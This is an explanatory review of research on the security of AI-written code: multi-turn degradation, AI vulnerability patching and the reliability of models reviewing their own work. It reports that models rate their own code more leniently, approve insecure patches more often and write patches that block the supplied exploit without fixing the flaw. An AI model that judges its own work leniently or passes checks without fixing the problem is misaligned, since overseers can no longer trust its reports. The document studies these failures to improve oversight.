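The SusVibes agents got one attempt at each feature, but developers rarely stop at a model's first version. They ask for additions, tell the model to improve the code, or report a flaw and request a patch. Researchers have tested all three and found that extra turns alone made the code worse, but often improved it when they gave the model something definite to check the code against.

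### The same tasks spread over three turns

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) presents MT-Sec, a benchmark built from 792 single-turn tasks in two older benchmarks, BaxBench and SecCodePLT. Each task has tests that run the code and check whether it works and whether it is secure. GPT-4o rewrote every task as three different conversations of three requests each.

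One of the original tasks is to write a function that runs a system command chosen by the user, with any arguments. In the "expansion" conversation, the user first asks for a function that takes no arguments, then one that takes a single argument, and finally the full version. In the "editing" conversation, the user first asks for a fixed command and then changes their mind. In the "refactoring" conversation, the user asks for the whole function and then for a tidier version.

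All three conversations end with the same function as the original task, so the original tests still apply. A program checked that each conversation still contained the details the tests depend on, such as function names and arguments, and GPT-4o tried again if something was missing. Three security experts then read all 2,376 conversations. For 93.1% of them, at least two experts agreed that the conversation contained everything the tests required, and the researchers rewrote the rest by hand.

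Rawal and colleagues tested 32 models and three agents that each ran GPT-5 in a different harness. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the two best models and the three agents produced code that was both secure and correct.

| Set-up | Single turn | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
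| GPT-5 in Aider | 53.0 | 25.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 50.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 52.5 | 27.2 | 35.1 | 40.3 |

The study's headline figure, a drop of 20 to 27%, is in percentage points and applies to the expansion conversations, mainly for the agents. In those conversations, GPT-5 in Aider lost 27 points, about half its single-turn score, while GPT-5 without a harness lost 16.5. Averaged over all three kinds of conversation, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 each lost about 12 points.

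Most of the drop came from code that no longer worked. Claude Opus 4 wrote working code on 64.6% of the single-turn tasks and 45.5% of the expansion tasks. The share of working code that was secure fell less, from 80% to 68%, and didn't fall at all in the refactoring conversations.

The drop seems to come from building on code that the model has already written, since the length of the conversation does not explain it. On the SecCodePLT tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 56.8% in a single turn and 58% when two unrelated requests came first, but 38.7% in expansion conversations. When the researchers put all three expansion requests into one long prompt, it scored 51.8%. Part of the expansion result may come from the scoring, because the researchers joined the code from all three turns before testing it, which could break some programs. They didn't do this for the editing conversations, where Claude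 Opus 4 still lost 10 points.

Many coding tools have the model return an edit as a diff instead of rewriting the whole program. In editing conversations, using diffs lowered o4-mini's score from 48.1% to 37.7% and raised its share of working but insecure code from 14.5% to 19.2%.

All these models date from 2024 and 2025. More importantly, nobody in these conversations asks the model to look for flaws. MT-Sec is good evidence that further turns alone don't make code secure, but it doesn't measure what happens when a user asks for better code.

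### Ten rounds of improvement

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with 10 pieces of C and Java code in which static analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times in a row, starting each round from its previous output. The researchers repeated this with four types of request, for faster code, new features, better security or general improvement. They checked the resulting 400 outputs with static analysis and by hand.

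The average number of vulnerabilities per output rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. In one case, a database function lost its protection against SQL injection in the second round, after a vague request to improve it. In another, GPT-4o removed a check on the size of a block of memory when asked to make the code faster.

Shukla and colleagues counted 158 distinct vulnerabilities after requests for features, 124 after requests for speed, 67 after general requests and 38 after requests for security. Even the security requests added about four flaws to each piece of code over ten rounds. GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions, or added layers of protection that didn't fit together. About 27% of the security rounds did make the code safer, mostly in the first three rounds.

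This is a weaker test of repair than it looks, because the starting code had no known flaws. The count could only go up at first, and a model told to improve sound code will usually change something. The experiment measures how much damage unsupervised revision does to good code, not whether a model can fix bad code. The study also tested only GPT-4o, which is long out of date, and gave it no test results or scanner reports between rounds. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely work this way and recommend no more than three rounds without a human review.

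Some newer evidence on functional correctness, though not on security, points in the same direction. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) reports that correctness fell over several rounds of refinement in every model tested, with drops ranging from 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano to 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both are small models, and a current leading model might do much better.

### Retries with tests or a checklist

Models did far better when they had test feedback. In a further experiment, Rawal and colleagues let Aider run the benchmark's own tests and try again after a failure. With OpenAI's o3, the secure-and-correct score on expansion tasks rose from 37.8% to 78.1% after one retry and to 92.7% after up to three. On single-turn tasks, it rose from 67.2% to 98.9%.

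These models could evidently write the secure version once a test had exposed the problem. But developers seldom have a complete set of security tests, and the invoice page had none. The scores after retries also slightly overstate the models' ability, because the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to grade them.

A written standard can partly take the place of tests. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, had five coding assistants build a small website with a login system. The underlying models included GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, the request included rules on passwords and sessions from NIST, the US standards agency. In another, the assistants received the rules along with their finished code, listed which rules the code met, partly met or missed, and then filled the gaps. This self-audit produced more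 complete protection than giving the assistants the rules at the start.

The result is encouraging and more recent than the GPT-4o study, but it covers one small application. Singh and colleagues also graded the code largely against rules the assistants had been given. The result therefore shows that a model can work through a checklist, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model would find a flaw that isn't on the list.

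A second pass also uses more model calls, so a fair comparison would give the alternatives the same number of calls. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) re-tested ten techniques for improving generated code on four models, allowing each technique the same 4, 8 or 16 calls. The simplest alternative was to generate several versions independently and have a program that relied heavily on static analysis choose the best. This matched or beat both self-refinement and a separate reviewer agent in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on measures that included two security benchmarks.

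Some of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to a second look may therefore have come from the extra computation. But choosing among versions only works if one of them is secure, and it doesn't identify what is wrong with an existing change. Kadam's result is more a reason to doubt self-refinement as a way of writing code than a reason to stop reviewing code.

### Patching a flaw that the model knows about

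A model asked to write a patch is given a description of the flaw, so it doesn't have to find it. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet studied this task for 1Password, the password manager company, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They picked six serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and the Exim mail server. Each official repair had required non-trivial changes to several files, functions or code paths. All six vulnerabilities became public between March and May 2026, too late for the models to have learned the repairs in training.

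GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per vulnerability. The researchers varied the prompt and whether the model worked in a single pass, made repeated attempts with a checking tool, or explored freely. They discarded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix. Both models then graded every remaining patch in a fresh context, and the researchers averaged the two grades because the models differed in how they graded their own work.

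1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the combined results:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without materially changing other behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. The actual rate rose to 31% when the prompt contained only carefully checked guidance about the flaw and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong.

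More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were also fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, the flaw let a user's input reach a component that could run it as code. Both models often added a filter that altered certain characters in the input before it got there. The sturdier repair replaces the component with a restricted one, so it no longer matters if the filter misses something.

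### Trail of Bits' reply

The security company Trail of Bits published a reply on 15 September 2026, calling the benchmark misleading. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), summarizes its objections: some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix, some forbade testing, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. After excluding patches that seemed to draw on the official repair, Trail of Bits also found that 86% of the rest (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit that came with the task.

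Trail of Bits has a stake in the argument. Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to repair open-source software, and 1Password's paper criticizes two of that project's patches. Hussain, a former Trail of Bits employee, also faults 1Password's paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research. The objections about the prompts are still sound, and 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have held the models back.

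Prompts with wrong guidance are useful because developers sometimes misdiagnose a flaw, but averaging them with the others is a problem. The 26.0% depends partly on how many misleading prompts the researchers included, so it isn't the success rate of any real way of working. The 31% is a better figure, but it is only five points higher, so misleading guidance explains only a small part of the low score. The bans on testing and the default settings may explain more.

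### Why blocking one exploit is not a full fix

The 86% and the 26.0% can both be right, because a patch can block the supplied exploit without being a complete repair. Every complete repair does block the exploit, so the share of complete repairs among the patches that Trail of Bits counted can't be higher than 86%, and it could be much lower. Wheeler points out that Trail of Bits itself says this.

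Suppose the report about the invoice page includes a script that opens another customer's invoice in the browser. A patch might add an ownership check to the page but not to the link that downloads the same invoice as a PDF. The script would fail, but customers could still download each other's invoices. Another patch might stop the script by blocking access to all invoices.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has many arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. One condition in the compiler contained the wrong number, so the compiler left the arguments unpacked in some calls. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have.

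The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. A coding agent instead added a check where the program crashed, to confirm that the value was a list. That stopped the reported crash, but other routines that read arguments had no such check and could still fail in the same way. And if the first argument was itself a list, the program passed the new check and continued with the wrong data.

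Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 repair tasks in C and C++ to measure how much difference stricter checks make. The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks. When the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, the pass rates fell to between 75% and 82%. When they also required the program to behave properly on harmless inputs, about half of the patches passed.

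Testing with the original input alone inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 across all 11 agents. Dividing Trail of Bits' 86% by that factor gives 47%, but this is only a rough indication of scale because the flaws and agents were different. Shen and colleagues also made the PatchBench tasks deliberately hard by choosing flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report, which penalizes agents that patch where the program crashed.

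Even a fuller set of automatic checks gives only an upper bound on the number of correct patches. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* cites an earlier test of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. The agent repaired 33 flaws correctly, but only about 62% of the patches that passed every automatic check were correct. Team Atlanta reports that newer agents do better, but it still inspects patches by hand to catch those that pass the checks without correctly repairing the flaw.

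### What remains of the 1Password result

The 26.0% comes from six flaws that the researchers chose for their difficulty, and Wheeler complains that news reports often left this out. The figure is therefore not a general success rate for AI patches. Models also graded the patches, and errors in their grades would affect every figure in the table. The narrower finding that current models often produce incomplete patches for complex flaws still holds, and PatchBench supports it with different flaws and with grading that runs the code.

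The study doesn't show that people would do better. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique, rightly points out that the paper gives no human figure to compare with the 26.0%. It adds that in the two projects where the paper did examine human repairs, the first repair was defective both times. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that complex repairs are hard for people too.

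Wheeler advises against assuming that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability, but says it is often good at fixes confined to a few neighbouring lines, especially when told what to fix. The missing ownership check on the invoice page is that sort of flaw, so the model that wrote the page would probably produce a good patch if a reviewer found the flaw and described it correctly. A wrong diagnosis could do real harm, since misleading guidance halved the success rate in 1Password's tests.

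Complex patches are harder to review. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging one often takes as much understanding of the code as writing a correct patch. Responding to 1Password, Anthropic said that reviewers should verify patches by running the code instead of only reading it, and that human experts should still make the final decision.

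## The Cross-Context Review experiment: a new session against the same session

A developer who wants a model to look for flaws in code it wrote can use the same session or open a new one. Song's *Cross-Context Review* compares the two directly. The first version, from March 2026, reported that a new session was clearly better. Summaries of that version still circulate, but the corrected second version makes a much narrower claim.

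### Thirty pieces of work and 150 planted errors

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten small Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each: a wrong fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in its real setting, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, it altered a line in a program that counts business days so that the program included Saturdays.

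Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. The table gives the corrected averages in percent.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The request, the writing conversation and the finished work | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 37.0 |
| Second look in the same session | All of that and a first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 31.9 |
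| New session with the request | The request and the finished work | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 34.1 |
| New session with the work only | The finished work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 40.7 |

Each figure is an average over individual reviews, so the F1 column is not exactly the harmonic mean of the precision and recall columns.

The new session given only the work had the highest F1, but it led the ordinary same-session review by just 1.5 points overall and 3.7 points on code. The overall lead came from precision. The same-session reviewers found slightly more of the planted errors but also raised more false alarms.

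### What the correction changed

Version 1 reported an F1 of 24.6% for same-session review and a statistically significant lead for the new session (p = 0.008), but the significance test used only the first of the three runs. Song later audited the records and found that 92% of the findings in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song, 2026). Song couldn't confirm that these findings were unedited model output and excluded the run, which raised the same-session score to 27.1%.

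The corrected analysis averages each piece's scores over the remaining runs and adjusts for the three comparisons. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two kinds of review were equally good, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

| New session with the work only, compared with | Lead in F1 (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Second look in the same session | 6.9 | 0.004 |
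| New session with the request | 4.8 | 0.057 |
| Single same-session review | 1.5 | 0.26 |

Only the lead over a second look is statistically significant. The other two results don't prove that the reviews are equally good, because 30 pieces of work are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Version 1 also said that the ranking was the same in all three runs. The F1 scores for each run, which Song published in October 2026, contradict this:

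| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded |
| Second look in the same session | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |
| New session with the request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| New session with the work only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |

The new session with only the work ranked first only in run 1. It led the second look by 18.5 points in run 1 and 2.5 points in run 2, and was slightly behind in run 3. Nearly all of its advantage over a second look comes from one run, so Song's description of that advantage as robust seems too strong. The new-session reviewers found 56 of the 150 errors in run 1 but only 29 in run 3, with the same model and the same work to review. That drop is much larger than most of the differences between the conditions.

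### What each comparison separates

In the main comparison, the same-session reviewer has both the conversation in which the work was written and the original request, while the new session has only the work. Even a significant difference between the two reviewers wouldn't show whether the conversation or the request caused it.

The new session with the request differs from same-session review mainly in lacking the conversation in which the code was written, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating that conversation's effect. Removing the conversation did not help, as the new session scored 23.8% against 27.1% for same-session review. However, Song didn't test that difference for significance, and the instructions also varied a little.

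The second look was meant to check whether any repeated review would do as well as a new session. But its prompt told the model to focus on parts it had not flagged before. Its recall was lower than that of a single review, which suggests that only findings from the second pass counted towards its score. If so, a model that followed the instruction lost credit for earlier findings it didn't repeat. That could explain part of the one significant result.

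A second review in a new session can also lower F1. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), one new-session review of the same 30 pieces had an F1 of 37.6%. Adding the findings of a second, independent session raised recall from 52.9% to 62.0% but lowered F1 to 26.3%. The scoring exaggerates the fall, because an error that both sessions found counted against precision as a duplicate. Judging by the published averages, leaving duplicates out would roughly halve the gap. When Song kept only the findings that at least two of three independent reviews agreed on, F1 was 39.3%, slightly higher than for the single review.

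### Records, language and scoring

Song is the experiment's only author, and Claude did most of the work, including writing the pieces, planting the errors, reviewing the results and writing the analysis scripts. A host session transcribed the 360 reviews into structured files without keeping the original output. In several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp, and nobody recorded the exact prompts the reviewers received. Song's audit therefore describes the remaining records as unverified rather than clean. Song deserves credit for publishing the audit, but nobody else can now check the reviews against what the model wrote.

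The language of the reviews also varied. According to version 2, same-session reviewers answered in Korean and both kinds of new session answered in English. Song argued that language alone couldn't explain the new session's lead, since the new session with the request also used English and did worse. But the October paper reports that in run 1, 20 of the 30 reviews from the new session with only the work were in English, while those in the other conditions were mostly in Korean. If that is right, Song's argument fails for the run in which the new session did best.

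It isn't clear whether the language difference raised or lowered the scores. Claude may reason better in English, but the scoring program favoured Korean. A finding earned points for naming the right line, naming the right type of error and sharing keywords with a Korean description of the error. It needed two points to count, and naming the exact line was worth three. A reviewer could therefore get credit for naming the right line even if the explanation was wrong. A correct explanation in English could fail if it didn't include a line number. The program also counted real defects as false alarms if nobody had planted them.

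The low absolute scores are therefore a poor measure of how many errors Claude can find. A single new-session review scored higher in *More Rounds, More Noise*, which Song attributes to a scoring program that handled Korean grammar better. Nearly all the reviews in that study were in Korean, which removes the language problem, but the study had no same-session reviewers for comparison.

The larger limitation for security review is that most of the planted errors were not vulnerabilities. One of the closest was in a tutorial on login tokens, where two kinds of token shared a signing key instead of having separate ones. The invoice page's missing ownership check would count as an omission, and the new session given only the work found 19% of omissions, compared with 48% of wrong facts. Those rates cover tutorials and scripts as well as code, so they suggest only that omissions are harder to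 notice.

### Anchoring on earlier decisions

Song proposes several reasons why a new session might review better. One is anchoring, in which early information pulls later judgements towards it. A reviewer that sees the writing conversation also sees the model's assumptions and its reasons for each choice, so it may justify the work instead of examining it. Song also cites *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) on models' leniency towards text in their own turn.

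The experiment is a weak test of anchoring because Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the same-session reviewer had no earlier reasoning in favour of them to defend. A better test would use mistakes that the model made and justified in the same session.

The results also show little sign of anchoring. Same-session reviews had slightly higher recall than new-session reviews, but should have missed more errors if the conversation had made reviewers defend the work. They also didn't miss a noticeably different set of errors. Of the errors found by at least one of two new-session reviews, both found 52% on average. For pairs with one review from each kind of session, the figure was 60%, but it should have been lower than 52% if the conversation had made reviewers overlook particular errors.

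The evidence of anchoring is stronger in other settings. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes "context pollution", in which a model's earlier mistakes carry over into its later answers. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), by researchers at UC San Diego and Microsoft, reports that a separate reviewing model can pick up the same mistakes.

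In the test conversations, a user revealed a task bit by bit, so the assistant's early guesses were often wrong. A separate analyser first worked out what the user wanted and then checked the assistant's work against it. The assistant received this analysis before giving its final answer. The table shows how often that answer was correct.

| What the analyser saw when working out the task | Maths | Code | Database queries |
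|---|---|---|---|
| No analyser | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| The user's messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| The assistant's messages as well | 40% | 11% | 8% |

Letting the analyser see the assistant's messages at this first step removed most or all of the benefit, and telling it to ignore them didn't fully restore it. These were single trials on small sets of deliberately difficult problems, and none was a security review. But they are a good reason to doubt that a new session is enough if it also receives the author's explanations.

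A bare verdict can also influence a security reviewer. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. The prompt said that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions after a "vulnerable" verdict than after a "safe" one, but it also flagged 32 points more of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 did the opposite, flagging 9 points fewer of the vulnerable functions and 11 points fewer of the harmless ones after a "vulnerable" verdict.

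Precision hardly changed, so the earlier verdict affected how readily the models reported a flaw but not how well they recognized one. If the writing conversation has the same effect as a "safe" verdict, removing it should increase both real findings and false alarms. Song's new-session reviewers instead had fewer false alarms and about the same recall.

### The length of the context

The other main explanation is that models get worse as their context grows. Song cites research in which 18 models performed steadily worse as inputs got longer, and other work in which models made less use of the middle of a long text. A new session avoids this by leaving out the conversation that produced the work under review.

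The experiment was probably a weak test of the effect of conversation length. Claude wrote each piece from a fixed prompt, so the writing conversations were likely far shorter than the 50,000 tokens that Song considers typical of production sessions. Starting a new session also removes both the length of the earlier conversation and its content. Separating their effects would require a reviewer whose session had an equally long but irrelevant history, and the experiment didn't include one.

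Some related security studies have varied how much code a model sees. On *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in Rust code, four models located the faulty lines better when given a single function than when given the whole package. Claude's F1 for finding them was 39.4% with the function and 17.9% with the package. Part of that drop is unsurprising, since a package contains many more lines that could be wrong.

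*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested whether models judge a function better when they also see code connected to it by function calls. Only three of twelve comparisons were statistically significant, and in all three the models did better with less context. Added code made results worse even in Kumar's short prompts, mainly on issues that should have gained the most from it because their explanation lay in unchanged parts of the same file.

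All three studies added code, while Song removed a conversation, so they are only indirect evidence on the length of a writing conversation.

### Whether the reviewer should see the request

The new session scored 4.8 points higher without the original request than with it, but the difference was just short of significance. Song's October paper repeats the comparison with reviewers from other companies. Withholding the request changed GPT-5.4's F1 from 32.3% to 32.1%, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 26.8% to 29.0% and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.0% to 27.0%. Song tested none of these changes for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews with no findings.

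Song suggests that a reviewer who sees the request checks whether the work complies with it and pays less attention to other faults. This is plausible for security, because requests often omit what the software should refuse. But a reviewer may also need the request to recognize a flaw. Without it, code that opens any invoice by number could be for the shop's accountants, who are allowed to see every invoice. The request shows that customers will use the code to open their own invoices, so failing to check who owns an invoice is a vulnerability.

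The evidence is too weak to justify withholding the request as a rule. In the context management experiment, the analyser also did best when it worked from the user's messages alone, which suggests that the user's words are less of a problem than the model's.

### Follow-up experiments

No independent group appears to have repeated Song's four-way comparison. Both of Song's follow-ups use the same 30 pieces of work, and the October paper also reuses the original Claude reviews, so neither is an independent replication.

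The October paper shows that a different model can find errors that another session of the same model misses. In the first run, two new-session reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (p = 0.006). But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from combining models. On code alone, Claude in a new session had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 with the request (40.7% against 37.2%). Claude was more precise (46.9% against 35.6%) but found slightly fewer of the errors (36.7% against 40.0%).

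In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on 116 programming problems. In a separate review call, a model received the problem and a draft and returned a final program, without being able to run the code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the tests.

| Author of the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
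|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably without seeing the conversation that produced them. Claude's review of its own drafts fixed three programs and broke three others. GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts worse, which is a risk when a reviewer rewrites code instead of reporting problems for someone to check. The study measured correctness, not security. It shows that a separate review can help, but because it had no same-session reviewer for comparison, it doesn't show that the separation caused the improvement.

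## The self-attribution experiment: models are more lenient with code in their own turn

In a conversation with a language model, the user's turn contains the request and anything the user pastes in, and the model's turn contains its reply. Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judges the same code differently depending on whose turn it is in. Unlike Song's reviewers, these models judged their own mistakes.

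### The same patch in three places

The researchers took issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported to open-source projects, and kept some that an older model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve. This made plausible but wrong patches more likely. Each model wrote a patch in a single pass, and the project's tests determined whether it worked. The model then rated the patch's correctness out of ten in three arrangements:

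- In a new context, the user presented the patch as a proposal, and nothing indicated who had written it.
- In the same turn, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one reply.
- In the next turn, the patch stood in the conversation as the model's previous reply, and the user asked for a rating.

A second test used insecure patches. The models rated the security risk of each one and said whether to approve it.

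Across ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ratings tended to be more favourable when the patch was in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias.

The experiment measured the effect of self-attribution on accuracy with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If you pick one passing and one failing patch at random, the AUROC is the probability that the passing patch has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 in the new context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This is equivalent to misranking about one pair in 100 in the new context and 11 in 100 in the same turn.

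The drop in AUROC means that Claude became worse at telling good patches from bad ones, perhaps because the ratings of failing patches rose while those of passing patches were already near the top of the scale. Adding one point to every rating would have left the AUROC unchanged, because the patches would have stayed in the same order. By contrast, when Shahriar and colleagues told models about an earlier verdict, it changed how readily the models reported flaws but hardly affected precision.

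In one security setting, models became five times as likely to approve insecure patches. Every patch in that test was insecure, so the test did not measure whether the models also approved more safe patches.

### Writing the code mattered more than being named as its author

Telling a model who had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. In a new context, its average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author.

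Telling models that they had written something had a clearer effect in *Who Flips?* (2026), which did not involve code. Seven models read arguments against answers they had given. They changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt said they had written the argument in an earlier session. The effect was below one point for two of the models, and accepting an argument is a different task from rating a patch, so the finding doesn't contradict the code results.

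The bias was also strongest on code the model had just written. When the researchers put other models' patches in Claude Sonnet 4's turn, its AUROC was still 0.99. Khullar and colleagues suggest that writing the code acts as a commitment that sways the model's later judgement, but they acknowledge that a model may sometimes notice that it did not write the inserted text.

This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. A company might test its reviewer on a fixed set of patches by people and other models, measure an AUROC of 0.99, and then use it in sessions where the true AUROC is 0.89.

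Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect on its ratings of risky code, although the bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases.

They recommend moving the code into a new context before asking for a judgement. The reviewer can also see the transcript of the earlier session, as long as it is presented as material from the user. This is less strict than Song's method, which withholds the conversation altogether, and it doesn't address the risk that a reviewer picks up mistakes from the author's explanations. Asking in the same session is tempting partly because it takes less compute, since the model has already processed the code and conversation.

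All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The prompts were simple and the conversations short, so the experiment doesn't show how large the bias is after hours of work on a real project. The bias was also weaker and less consistent when models judged essays and quiz answers that they had not produced themselves.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui found a related effect with errors that the model had not made. Tsui inserted the same error either in the model's reply or in the user's message, let the model continue, and checked whether it reached the right answer. In one example, the error was giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model corrected the user at some length, but ended its turn without comment when the same text was in its own reply.

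The "self-correction blind spot" is the relative loss between the two arrangements:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn) / (success rate with the error in the user's turn)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% in its own turn has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. This figure is relative to each model's recovery rate on errors in the user's message, so it is not the share of all errors that the models missed.

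The 14 models did not have extended reasoning, and the main tests covered arithmetic and mathematics. Tests of logic and object tracking gave a similar average, 62.8%. The blind spot was smaller in the two commercial models that Tsui could test, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The models could usually correct the error but didn't start to. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to ordinary training datasets, which rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. The median example in these datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while the median example contains 30 in one dataset written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Further training on 5,306 examples of correction cut the blind spot by 76%, which supports this explanation.

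This kind of blind spot differs from self-preference, a model's tendency to favour work that resembles its own. Tsui's main comparison uses identical text in both arrangements, so style can't explain the difference. Moving the text to the user's turn removes the blind spot by definition, but self-preference can persist even in a new session because the code still resembles the model's own work.

### What a new session leaves in place

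Tsui also tested models on errors that they had made naturally and left uncorrected in mathematical and factual answers. When these errors were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest, and may have again missed others that they could have caught.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) is the closest newer test. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each supplied 109 pairs of solutions to programming requests. Each pair came from two attempts by the same model, one that passed hidden tests and one that failed them. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 solutions, each in a new session that didn't identify the solution's author. Reviewers could write and run their own tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

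| Reviewer | Accepted its own wrong code | Accepted other models' wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

For the other four reviewers, the difference was no more than five points and could have been chance.

Some current models are more lenient with their own code even in a new session that doesn't name the author. The GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code (14% to 34%) than of other models' correct code (45% to 61%). They accepted more of their own code whether it was right or wrong, which suggests a lower standard more than an inability to see particular mistakes.

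One explanation is self-preference. Another is that the reviewer interprets an unclear request the same way it did when writing the code, so it considers its own solution correct and a different one wrong. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also included no same-session reviews, so it doesn't show whether newer models still have the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured.

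Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted the correct solution and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC of 0.99 came from an easier test. Khullar and colleagues compared patches for different issues, so a model could do well partly by giving low ratings to attempts at hard issues. Both solutions in a BOBA pair answer the same request, and the wrong one had been submitted as finished after its author had a chance to test it. The 0.99 is useful for comparing the three arrangements, but it doesn't mean that a new session finds nearly every bad patch.

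The BOBA errors were functional. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for security errors. The researchers used Z3, a program for proving logical statements, to confirm vulnerabilities in generated code, then asked each model to review its own vulnerable output. The models flagged 70 of 89 cases (79%). They could evidently recognize most of the flaws when asked, which supports a separate review. But all 89 cases were vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

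Even in a new session, a reviewer told that a change is safe tends to find fewer flaws. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that framing sways models' judgements of vulnerabilities. Withholding the description of the change removes that influence.

### How far models share their errors

A new session of the same model has the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. If those weights lead it to leave out an ownership check when writing code, they may also lead it to miss the omission when reviewing the code.

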